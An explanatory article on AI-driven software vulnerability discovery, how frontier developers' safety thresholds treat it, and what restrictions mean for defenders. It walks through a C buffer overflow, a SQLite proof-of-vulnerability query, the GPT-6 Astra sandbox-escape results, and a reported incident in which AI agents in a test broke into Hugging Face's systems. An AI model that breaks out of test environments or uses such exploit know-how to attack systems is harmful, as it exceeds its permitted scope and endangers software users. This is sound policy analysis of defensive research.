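# AI vulnerability discovery as a hazard trigger, and what it would mean for software defence

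## What is AI vulnerability discovery, and what is a hazard trigger?

AI vulnerability discovery is the use of AI models, mostly large language models, to find security flaws in software. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner does not permit. Coding mistakes cause many vulnerabilities, but so do bad settings and unplanned interactions between systems. For this reason, *Vulnerability*, a definition from CERT/CC, which has coordinated the handling of such flaws for decades, covers any condition that "allows the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

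A hazard trigger is a capability that, once an AI model has it, requires someone to test the model further, add safeguards, limit who may use it, or stop its release. The companies that build the most advanced models have written such triggers into their safety policies, and the ability to find software vulnerabilities is one of them. The same companies and several governments also promote AI as a way to make software safer.

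### One flaw, from discovery to exploit

Suppose that a photo viewer, written in the programming language C, can display captions. Each picture file holds one byte giving the caption's length, followed by the caption itself. The viewer sets aside 64 bytes of memory and copies the caption in:

```c
char caption[64];
unsigned char length = fgetc(file);  // 0 to 255, taken from the file
fread(caption, 1, length, file);     // copies up to that many bytes
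```

The viewer never checks whether `length` is more than 64. Ordinary photos do no harm because their captions are short, but whoever makes the file also chooses the length. If that byte is 200, the viewer copies 200 bytes into a space for 64, and the extra 136 overwrite whatever the program keeps next to that space in memory. This is an old and common mistake. MITRE's *CWE-120*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, calls it "Classic Buffer Overflow".

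Someone now notices that the viewer never checks the caption length. The flaw is a zero-day as long as the maintainers do not know about it. The finder has only a one-sentence description at this point, but a programmer could use it to fix the viewer in a minute, and it would show an attacker where to start.

The finder next produces a proof of vulnerability, an input that shows the flaw is real without giving an attacker control. (Practitioners usually say "proof of concept", a looser term that sometimes includes working attack code.) Here it is a photo with 200 in the length byte, which crashes the viewer when opened. Maintainers can use the file to confirm that the flaw exists and later to test their repair. An attacker can only annoy people by crashing a photo viewer, but crashing other software can be serious in itself. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos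 Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI developer Anthropic announced in April 2026, found the flaw, which would let a stranger crash a machine over the network.

Under coordinated disclosure, the finder then reports the flaw privately to the maintainers and publishes it only after they have had time to fix it. Some vendors run a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for valid reports. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists the next steps: the vendor checks the report, ranks it against the others in the queue, prepares a fix and tells the public, and users install the fix. Reports vary a great deal in how much work they leave to the vendor. According to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and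 colleagues, 2026), when Anthropic sent flaws to Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, Mozilla's engineers said the reports were trustworthy because they included a minimal test case, a detailed proof and a candidate patch.

During this private period, only the finder, the vendor and perhaps a coordinator should be able to use knowledge of the flaw. Anthropic limits the period to 90 days, with a possible extension of up to 45 days. Secrecy protects users only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime, and a second party does sometimes find the same vulnerability independently, which is called rediscovery. For this reason, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and four partner bodies warn in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk. They also warn that an embargo with many participants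 is more likely to leak.

The patch for the photo viewer is one line, `if (length > 64) return;`, placed before the copy. It protects everyone who installs it, but attackers can also find the flaw by comparing the old version with the new. Researchers call a flaw that is public but not yet patched everywhere an N-day. WannaCry, the malicious program that spread around the world in 2017, struck 59 days after the relevant patch. AI models have shortened the time between a patch and a working exploit. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave Mythos Preview recent patches to Firefox's JavaScript engine. They ran the engine on its own, outside the browser, and the model produced a first working exploit in just under an hour. Those patches took a median of 19 days to reach users in a Firefox release.

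An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability to gain something, such as control of the machine. To exploit the photo viewer, an attacker would have to choose the 136 spilled bytes so that they overwrite data controlling what the program does, which is much harder than causing a crash. Operating systems also randomise the layout of memory, place guard values beside buffers and confine programs in sandboxes, and an attacker must usually get past several of these protections. Although this account describes the exploit last, an attacker can write one the day after discovery, before any report exists, or a month after the patch. Exploits also help defenders judge how severe a flaw is, decide which patches come first and check that protections hold, according to *ExploitGym*, a test of how well AI agents build exploits.

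### What a model adds to older methods

The traditional way to find a flaw is to read the code. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, wrote that much of the team's work still relied on manual audits and reverse engineering (reconstructing how a program works from its compiled form). A careful reader who opened the right file would quickly spot the caption flaw, but might never open it, because large programs have thousands of files.

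Static analysis uses software to read source code without running it. To catch the photo viewer's mistake, such a tool might have a rule that warns whenever code uses a number from a file to set how much to copy without checking that number first. Rules like this also flag safe code, for instance when the tool fails to connect a check elsewhere in the program to the copy, and people then have to sort through the warnings.

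Fuzzing tests a program by feeding it masses of altered inputs and watching for crashes. *VulnLLM-R* (2025), which describes a model trained for vulnerability detection, says that fuzzing produces no false positives and supplies the input that triggers the flaw, but that its main weakness is inefficiency. Glazunov and Brand consider that precision a significant reason why fuzzing spread much more widely than static analysis. Testers often pair it with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program as soon as it touches memory outside its proper bounds, so that even a small overflow shows up as a crash. Fuzzing the photo viewer this way would crash it within an afternoon, because 191 of the 256 values its length byte can take are too large.

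Other flaws need a much stranger input. FFmpeg, a library that many services use to handle video, divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice owns which part of the picture. The table uses the value 65,535 to mark parts that no slice owns yet. Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so their slice numbers never reach 65,535. But a frame with 65,536 slices has a slice with that number, and when the decoder mistakes it for the marker, it writes outside its memory. Random changes to a video file will practically never produce such a frame. Carlini and colleagues report that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed the flaw since 2010, and that Mythos Preview found it. They did not consider it critical and thought it would be hard to exploit, so the case is evidence about AI's ability to find flaws, but not much evidence about the damage those flaws could cause.

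Finding that bug required understanding what the marker was for, and this ability to read for intent is a language model's main contribution. Anthropic's researchers put the program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, forms a hypothesis about what might go wrong, and runs the program to test it, adding debugging code where that helps. It then either reports that it found nothing or describes the bug, with a proof and steps to reproduce it. For the photo viewer, it would infer that `caption` is meant for short text, see that the length comes from an untrusted file, create a picture with a length of 200 and open it. To cover a large project, the researchers had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, assigned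 separate copies of the model to different files, and asked a final copy whether each report was real and worth attention.

Glazunov and Brand's work on Naptime, the forerunner of Google's Big Sleep agent, showed that models are much better at finding vulnerabilities when they can run programs and check the results. They tested GPT-4 Turbo on a set of small programs with buffer overflows, scoring a single attempt in each setup. The model scored 0.02 out of 1 when it had to answer straight away, and 0.71 when it had room to reason, a code browser, a debugger, a way to run scripts and an automatic check of the outcome. Glazunov and Brand pointed out that these were artificial puzzles in which there was always a bug to find.

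By early 2026 the method worked on one of the best-tested programs in the world. Ben Asher and colleagues used an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, to scan nearly 6,000 of Firefox's source files over two weeks and sent Mozilla 112 reports. All of them described real bugs, but only 22 were vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. Even when a crash proves that a bug exists, someone still has to decide whether it matters for security.

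Automatic checking is less effective for logic flaws, such as a login page that lets in a visitor who has no password. These flaws don't cause a crash, so fuzzers miss nearly all of them. Mythos Preview found a number of such flaws, but without the near-certain confirmation that AddressSanitizer provides for memory errors.

Language models can be combined with older tools. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a system in which models mark suspicious points in the code and a fuzzer tests them. The system found 41 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 19 open-source projects, and maintainers had confirmed 26 of them when the paper came out. A cyber reasoning system is a program that both finds and patches flaws without human help. Teams built such systems for the AI Cyber Challenge run by DARPA, the US military's research agency.

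### What a trigger can set off

Developers of advanced models publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage severe risks. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the common pattern, in which a developer names a risk, sets a threshold, tests its models and takes further measures when a model reaches the threshold. The report comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. A capability threshold is the written level of ability at which those further measures begin. Developers could instead base thresholds on the computing power used in training, an estimated level of risk, or a particular disaster that the model would make possible. Most chose ability, which tracks danger better than computing power does and is easier to measure than risk.

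Many thresholds are about uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with other available tools. Nearly every company mentions zero-days in some form. "Hazard trigger" is a broader term than "threshold" because a law or regulator could also impose one. Either way, deciding whether a model has reached it takes judgment. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to weigh several kinds of test together because a single result is unlikely to be conclusive.

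Vulnerability discovery is an awkward hazard trigger because finding a flaw is the same act whether the finder means to fix it or use it. The photo viewer's maintainer and a thief would read the same three lines of code, suspect the same flaw and build the same picture to test for it. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) acknowledges that defensive and offensive work often rely on the same knowledge and techniques. Anthropic's researchers observed that Mythos Preview's skills at patching and exploiting vulnerabilities both came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

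How much this hurts defenders depends on what the trigger leads to. The mildest consequence is that the developer runs further evaluations, perhaps with outside experts, before deciding anything else. Defenders may wait longer for the model, but nobody turns down their requests.

Safeguards against misuse can also hinder defenders. A developer can screen a model's inputs and outputs, train it to refuse certain requests, or monitor accounts for signs of abuse. But when the photo viewer's maintainer asks for a file that crashes the program, the request reads the same as an attacker's, so a filter strict enough to stop the attacker will sometimes stop the maintainer. Knowing who is asking and what the target is helps, but a filter often lacks that information. OpenAI concedes that no system can fully prevent misuse in this field "without severely impacting defensive uses".

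Limiting access to a model puts the defenders who are left out at a disadvantage. Under vetted access, a developer gives a model's stronger security abilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. Anthropic went further with Mythos Preview and withheld the whole model from general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a selected group of large companies and to organisations that maintain critical software. According to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Anthropic's main worry was the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into complete attacks, not its ability to find them. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, found that companies with access more than doubled the vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to Chinese and Russian technology companies without it. Small organisations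 may also lack the staff to get through demanding vetting, and if one volunteer maintains the photo viewer, that volunteer may never get access.

The most drastic consequence is a halt to either a model's release or its development. If a developer halts only the release, it can still use the model to search other people's code and report what it finds, as Anthropic was already doing before it announced Mythos Preview. Maintainers cannot run the model themselves, so they depend on the developer's choice of targets. If development stops, the stronger model never exists, and neither defenders nor attackers can use it. However, the halt does not bind other developers, and the missing check in the photo viewer remains unfixed until somebody finds the flaw another way.

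## Do AI safety frameworks already use vulnerability discovery as a trigger?

In January 2026, none of six leading AI developers' safety frameworks treated vulnerability discovery alone as a trigger. Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI included finding new vulnerabilities in their thresholds, but only in combination with exploitation or a larger attack. Google DeepMind's threshold did not mention vulnerabilities. A model that could find many vulnerabilities but exploit none of them would probably have stayed below all six thresholds.

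The industry's summary can give a different impression. The Frontier Model Forum wrote in February 2026 that nearly every company treats "discovery of zero-day exploits" as a major marker. That phrase doesn't distinguish between finding a flaw and building an exploit for it.

The Forum also gives discovery only a secondary role. It found that most cyber thresholds reflect a worry that a model will either let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or carry out whole attacks without a person. Finding a new zero-day exploit is one of five abilities that the Forum lists as signs that a model may be close to doing either. The others are planning an attack, writing complex malware, gaining higher privileges inside a system, and attacking a hardened target (one with strong, up-to-date defences) without help.

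### What the thresholds require

The table gives the wording the Forum collected in January 2026 and later versions from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It includes only one of Meta's three cyber thresholds, the one about vulnerabilities.

| Threshold | Part played by discovery | Who gains, and compared with what | Target or harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, January 2026 | Necessary, along with automated exploitation | Moderately skilled people, compared with public research and tools | "High-value" vulnerabilities |
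| Anthropic, January 2026 | An example (finding zero-day exploit chains) | No skill level or baseline | Sophisticated, destructive attacks |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No cyber threshold in this policy | – | – |
| Google DeepMind, January and April 2026 | None | Any user, compared with a world without generative AI | Severe harm from high-impact attacks |
| Meta, January 2026 | Necessary, along with reliable exploitation | The model must beat defenders to the flaw | Popular software that follows best practice |
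| Meta, April 2026 | Necessary, along with exploitation | Far cheaper or faster than without frontier AI, for flaws that take expert teams a month or more to find | Popular software, with large-scale casualties or significant financial loss |
| Microsoft High, January 2026 | An example (finding zero-day exploit chains) | People with low to medium skill | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
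| Microsoft Critical, January 2026 | Necessary, along with exploitation, unless the model gives experts new attack strategies | People with low skill, or well-resourced experts | Major vulnerabilities, or hardened targets |
| OpenAI High, January 2026 | Necessary, along with exploitation, unless the model automates whole attacks | No skill level, but the model must remove a bottleneck | "Operationally relevant" vulnerabilities, or reasonably hardened targets |
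| OpenAI Critical, January 2026 | Necessary, along with working exploits, unless the model devises and carries out new kinds of attack | The model works without human help | Many hardened critical systems, or hardened targets |

Amazon's wording comes closest to a discovery trigger. A model reaches the threshold if it helps a moderately skilled person "discover new, high-value vulnerabilities" and also automates their exploitation. Amazon's example of moderate skill is an undergraduate-level understanding of offensive security. If a model helps the photo viewer's maintainer spot the missing length check and build a picture that crashes the program, it has shown only the discovery half of the threshold, not automated exploitation.

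Anthropic and Microsoft treated vulnerability discovery as one example among several. Both were concerned with destructive attacks, and gave "zero-day exploit chains" as one way a model might make them easier. An exploit chain is a series of exploits used in sequence, such as one that runs code inside a browser followed by one that escapes the browser's sandbox. Building a chain requires finding the flaws, but also writing exploits for them that work together.

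Discovery can still count at Google DeepMind, although less directly. The *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes how the company studied several high-impact attacks, worked with experts to estimate what each step had cost, and then considered how far AI could reduce those costs. If finding a flaw was an expensive step in one of those attacks, a model that finds flaws cheaply would move closer to the threshold.

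The baseline for uplift matters more as capable models spread. Suppose a free model can already find and exploit the caption flaw, and Amazon develops another that is equally good at it. Amazon compares its model with publicly available research and tools, so it could conclude that the new one adds nothing material. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses a baseline without generative AI, so a competitor's release would not keep a Google model below the threshold. When Google DeepMind later decides whether its safeguards are good enough, though, it can consider whether another public model has the same ability and weaker protections.

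Uplift tests also count help a model gives defenders, since a volunteer who maintains an open-source library may well have the moderate skill that Amazon describes. The Frontier Model Forum adds that words like "significant", "meaningful" and "material" are ambiguous, so each developer has to judge how much uplift is too much. It also points out that most frameworks focus on low-skilled attackers and contain little about expert, well-funded groups, which may be able to do the most harm.

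If a threshold requires hardened targets, a model can do more defensive work without crossing it. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers "many hardened real world critical systems", which excludes the photo viewer. A model could find flaws in thousands of neglected libraries, where much defensive work is needed, and remain below Critical. It might still reach OpenAI's High threshold if it could exploit those flaws and they were useful in real attacks. But developers haven't agreed on what counts as well protected, and the Forum thinks they may need to.

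### How the wording changed during 2026

In January, Meta had the only threshold that depended on what defenders could do. It covered the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical zero-days "before defenders can find and patch them". This addresses the danger directly, because a flaw that maintainers have already fixed everywhere is of little use to an attacker. It also gives a developer a reason to let defenders use a model first, since their head start might keep the model below the threshold. But before release, the developer would need a prediction of how fast thousands of maintainers will find flaws, fix them and distribute the patches.

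Meta dropped the clause in April. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* aims to prevent automated discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. Meta tests for a scenario in which a model finds and exploits flaws that would take teams of human experts a month or more, on average, to find. The model must do this for much less money or time than would be possible without frontier AI. Meta now includes a risk only if it can simulate how the harm would come about, and a month of expert work is easier to simulate than outpacing every maintainer. That may be why Meta dropped the clause, though Meta does not explain the change.

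Meta's revised wording measures a flaw's difficulty by how long it takes to find, which makes discovery more prominent in the test, although exploitation is still required. The wording no longer mentions defenders. If a model meets the description, a head start for maintainers can no longer keep it below the threshold, though it might count as a safeguard. Meta releases such a model only after safeguards have brought the risk back to "moderate or lower".

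Anthropic went further and removed the cyber threshold from its policy. It published a complete rewrite on February 24, eleven days after the date of the Forum's report. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but none for cyber attacks. The policy focuses on the most severe harms, such as existential threats, and Anthropic covers some legal requirements in separate documents.

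The change log entries after February contain no mention of a cyber threshold, so Anthropic probably removed the old wording in the rewrite. If so, the policy had no cyber threshold when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April. That decision, the most consequential restriction of an AI model over its security abilities up to that point, would then have been based on the company's judgment at the time rather than on a threshold set in advance in its main safety policy.

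Google DeepMind also revised its framework in April, but left the cyber threshold unchanged. The revision added "tracked capability levels" for significant harms that fall short of severe, but none of them covers cyber. If a model crosses the cyber threshold, the company recommends only moderately strict protection against theft of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), partly because automated cyber-defence could limit the damage if somebody stole them.

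### The threshold that fired: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had treated its strongest models as High in cybersecurity since February 2026. On August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development. It had reached this conclusion the night before. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the weights. It also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent.

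OpenAI confirmed the designation on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released GPT-6 Astra to the public two days later. Reaching the highest level of OpenAI's framework therefore did not prevent the model's release. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks, but did not say how much sooner it would otherwise have released the model.

Some of the delay was also due to an incident earlier in the summer, when AI agents taking the ExploitGym test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, while it strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. It held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the main one on August 28.

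#### Evidence of exploitation and of discovery

Most of the benchmarks behind the designation measured exploitation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes ExploitBench, which has 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model receives a description of each flaw and the patch that fixed it, so it doesn't have to find the flaws itself. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI cautioned that it may have seen some of the flaws during training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different V8 flaw and exploited that instead.

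ExploitGym also starts from known flaws. Each of its 869 challenges gives the model a description and a proof of vulnerability, and the model gets credit only if it then runs its own code on the target. Astra did better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High.

OpenAI built a new version of ExploitBench from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff, so that Astra was less likely to remember the answers. Astra again did much better than Sol. It also found two zero-days and used them in its attacks, which is direct evidence of discovery, although the test was meant to measure exploitation of known flaws. OpenAI began reporting both zero-days to the maintainers.

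Only SEC-bench Pro made discovery the whole task. It contains 183 known vulnerabilities in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox, and the model has to find a flaw and supply a proof of concept that triggers it, but does not have to write an exploit. OpenAI used the benchmark in the system card but did not mention it when announcing the designation.

The tests closest to the wording of the threshold required both abilities. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and of an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls the machine), some common research tools and up to 64 subagents, and told it to break in. The experts could supervise for safety and check results, but not offer ideas or point the model towards promising code. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then realised that the copy they had supplied lacked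 some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. When the browser opened a web page, the finished exploit escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer.

Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of the operating system within 12 hours, finding several previously unknown flaws along the way. OpenAI's announcement describes a chain that combined several of these flaws, but its system card describes an exploit that used one.

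The security company Irregular, an outside tester, got more mixed results. Its FrontierCyber test uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. The successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One let a stranger read and change any data in a widely used database system. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Most of the medium and hard challenges also went unsolved, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

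The public evidence clearly shows that Astra can find and exploit new flaws in at least some well-protected systems without help. The evidence that it can do so in "many" of them, as the threshold requires, is weaker, because OpenAI describes only two such targets in detail and Irregular's results suggest otherwise. OpenAI withheld the product names and attack details to protect users who may not yet have patches, so outsiders cannot easily check its judgment. It was sensible to act on this evidence, given the harm that could follow from wrongly concluding that Astra was below the threshold.

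The designation depended on exploitation, because Astra would not have met either condition for Critical if it had found the same flaws but failed to build any exploits. A trigger based on discovery alone would have fired much sooner, since Claude Opus 4.6 was already finding serious vulnerabilities in Firefox in early 2026.

#### What the designation meant for defenders

OpenAI made Astra available to the public from September 3, but at first limited advanced security work to a small group of testers, with a programme for vetted defenders to follow. It trained the model to refuse more harmful requests. On a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyber attacks, Astra refused 91.5% and Sol 59%. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a stricter version, which also refuses most requests that could serve either attack or defence.

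These safeguards cover more than the threshold does. A model reaches Critical only if it can exploit what it finds or carry out attacks, yet the system card lists "scaled agentic vulnerability research" among the activities that OpenAI restricts for users outside its access programme. This means sending AI agents through large amounts of code to look for flaws, which is how Anthropic's researchers found the bugs in Firefox and FFmpeg. Repeated attempts can also lead OpenAI to restrict or suspend an account. So even when a threshold doesn't count discovery alone, the developer may still block it as an early step towards exploitation.

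Defenders lose more when they need to show that a flaw is exploitable. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit with standard access and 92% with access for vetted defenders. But Sol had completed only 5% with standard access, before any model reached Critical, so most of this restriction predates the September designation.

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it expected the safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend", and warned that extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that the company acknowledged the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses. OpenAI also warned that the monitoring it had added, in case Astra took harmful actions nobody had asked for, could interrupt long tasks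 with no obvious connection to security.

Neither the announcement nor the system card estimates how many real defensive projects the safeguards stopped, or how many flaws stayed unpatched as a result. The completion rates come from OpenAI's test requests, so they show which kinds of work standard users lose, but not how often those users need to do that work.

### What the EU and California require

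Public rules on advanced AI also cover cyber risk. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act partly to the companies' frameworks, which helps explain why the rules resemble them.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter must assess four specified risks, including cyber offence, the risk that a model could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks. The Code gives automated vulnerability discovery, along with generating exploits and scaling up attacks, as an example of how a model might make such attacks more damaging. This makes discovery something for developers to examine, but the Code does not require them to restrict a model merely because it finds flaws. Developers also set their own levels of acceptable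 risk.

California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, does not name vulnerability discovery. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For cyber attacks, the definition covers a model that carries out an attack without meaningful human oversight. On a plain reading, this excludes a person who uses a model to find a flaw and then directs the attack, which is the case most uplift thresholds are meant to cover.

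California lets companies set their own thresholds. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet this requirement, and it covers cyber offence even though the company's main policy no longer has a threshold for it. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, said that it would make voluntary safety commitments legally enforceable. California could therefore hold a developer to a discovery trigger written into such a framework, but the law doesn't require developers to include one.

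## What did Big Sleep and DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge show?

Google's Big Sleep, an agent for finding vulnerabilities, and DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for cyber reasoning systems, both used AI to find flaws so that they could be fixed. Neither depended on writing exploits, so they show what discovery can do for defenders without exploitation, which most safety frameworks also require for a hazard trigger.

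### Big Sleep's first flaw in SQLite

Project Zero and Google DeepMind developed Big Sleep, an AI agent, from the earlier Naptime project. In October 2024 the team reported the agent's first real-world vulnerability, in the database engine SQLite. The team believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software (Google Project Zero, 2024).

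The team had the agent search SQLite using variant analysis, which starts from a problem that somebody has already fixed and looks for similar ones. The team collected recent changes to SQLite's code, removed the trivial ones, then gave the agent a change with its description and asked it to look for related problems in the current code. The team thought this suited the models of the time better than an open-ended search, because the agent began with a concrete theory about what might be wrong.

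The successful run used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model. After reading the change, the agent suspected that SQLite mishandled certain conditions in database queries. It adapted a test that came with the change, but the test needed an extension that its copy of SQLite lacked. It then searched the source code for a built-in feature that would exercise the same code, chose one called `generate_series`, and wrote a query that crashed the program. Its theory had been vague up to that point, and the flaw it hit was only loosely related to the change it had started from. After the crash, the agent worked out the cause precisely and produced a one-line proof of vulnerability:

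```sql
SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;
```

SQLite numbers a table's columns from 0, but uses −1 for ROWID, a row's built-in identifier. One function subtracted 1 from the column number and used the result as a position in a list. For ROWID, that position was −2, before the start of the list, so SQLite overwrote whatever was stored there. The FFmpeg code also mishandled a number with a special meaning.

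In the agent's copy of SQLite, a debugging check caught the bad position and stopped the program. Release builds leave that check out, and the team found that the stray write would then damage a pointer the program uses moments later, so the flaw was probably exploitable. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the day they received the report, before any official release contained it.

With a proof this short, fuzzing should arguably have caught the flaw years earlier. Part of the reason it didn't is that hardly anyone had fuzzed this code. The team found that OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source projects, tested SQLite without `generate_series`, and that another test setup contained an older, unaffected version of the faulty function. The team also ran AFL, a popular fuzzer, for 150 CPU-hours without finding the flaw, but AFL is poorly suited to SQL because most random changes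 to a query make it invalid. Big Sleep had found a flaw that existing tests missed, but the team thought that a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as effective.

### The flaw that attackers already had

In July 2025, Google announced in *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, which was "known only to threat actors and was at risk of being exploited". Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attack in this way.

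According to a Google spokesperson quoted in The Record's *Google says 'Big Sleep' AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, Google's threat intelligence group had found traces of attackers preparing to use a zero-day but could not identify the flaw. It passed the clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find it. Joyce (2025) added in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that a person doing the agent's job would have had to pore over two versions of the source code. This suggests that the agent also compared versions, though Google has not described the search.

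Google declined to say who the attackers were or what the clues were. It also hasn't explained how it knew that nobody else knew about the flaw, or how close the attack was. The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical SQLite Vulnerability* (2025) describes the flaw as a memory corruption bug in SQLite versions before 3.50.2, which attackers can exploit only if they can feed their own SQL statements to an application. Google called the flaw critical, but its severity score of 7.2 out of 10 counts as "high" on the standard scale.

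So outsiders can confirm that the flaw existed, but they must rely on Google's claim that attackers were about to use it. If Google is right, the case is valuable evidence for defence, because discovery stopped attackers from using a flaw they already knew about. It is weaker evidence about rediscovery, because Google's staff were working from signs of the attackers' activity.

### From old flaws to new code

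Big Sleep has since become part of routine work at Google. Walker wrote in July 2025 that the company was also using it to make widely used open-source projects more secure. During 2025 the agent found bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine and graphics code. Google keeps a public list of the disclosed bugs that the agent has found.

By July 2026, Big Sleep and CodeMender, a Google DeepMind agent that repairs code, were checking all changes to Chrome every 24 hours. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that this kept more than 20 vulnerabilities, at least one of them critical, out of production in May. This use of discovery, which Project Zero had hoped for in 2024, may be the best one for defence because attackers never get a released version containing the flaws.

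Big Sleep's share of the wider improvement in Chrome is unknown. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two successive releases, more than in the previous 23 combined, but did not say how many AI had found. In early 2026 the Chrome team built a separate Gemini agent, which found a way out of the browser's sandbox that had gone unnoticed for more than 13 years. Outside researchers also contributed, sending Chrome more bug reports by March than in all of 2025.

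### The rules of the AI Cyber Challenge

Google chose its own targets and decided which results to publish. The AI Cyber Challenge gives a better view of failures, because seven rival systems faced the same tasks and the organisers kept the records. DARPA ran it from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, the US government's health research agency, and 42 teams entered. *SoK* (2026) gives the fullest account. Zhang, Park and their colleagues include competitors and organisers, and they had access to the finalists' code and the competition database.

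In the final, in August 2025, the systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source projects written in C and Java, including the download tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. They wrote most of the flaws by hand, inspired by old ones, so that models could not reproduce memorised answers. Since the rest of the code was real, the systems could also find flaws that nobody had planted. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The systems had 12 hours for tasks that involved searching a whole project and six hours for those that involved examining a recent change.

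A proof of vulnerability earned up to 2 points and a patch up to 6. Organisers also sent out static analysis warnings, some of them false, and a system earned up to 1 point for correctly judging whether a warning was real. A system could also submit a bundle, which matched the proof, patch and warning for the same flaw. A correct bundle earned up to 7 points, but a single wrong match turned the gain into a loss. The scoring reflected how much developer time each submission would save or waste.

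Speed and accuracy counted too. The value of a proof, patch or verdict fell steadily to half by the deadline. The organisers then multiplied a team's points on each task by

1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of its submissions that were accurate. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing, and one that was right 40% of the time lost 13%.

Suppose a system had a 12-hour task on the photo viewer. It would earn 1.75 points for submitting the crashing picture after three hours and 4.5 for submitting a correct patch after six. Matching the two would add half their combined value, about 3.1 points, for a total of nearly 9.4. If half the system's submissions on the task were wrong, the total would drop to about 8.8.

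A system could earn up to 12 points for a flaw with no warning attached, but at most 2 if it proved that the flaw existed and didn't fix it. Exploits earned no points.

The organisers tested each patch against their own proofs and those from every team. If a system patched the photo viewer with `if (length == 200) return;`, its own picture would no longer crash the program, but another team's picture with a length of 180 still would, so the patch would fail.

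### How the systems combined fuzzing with language models

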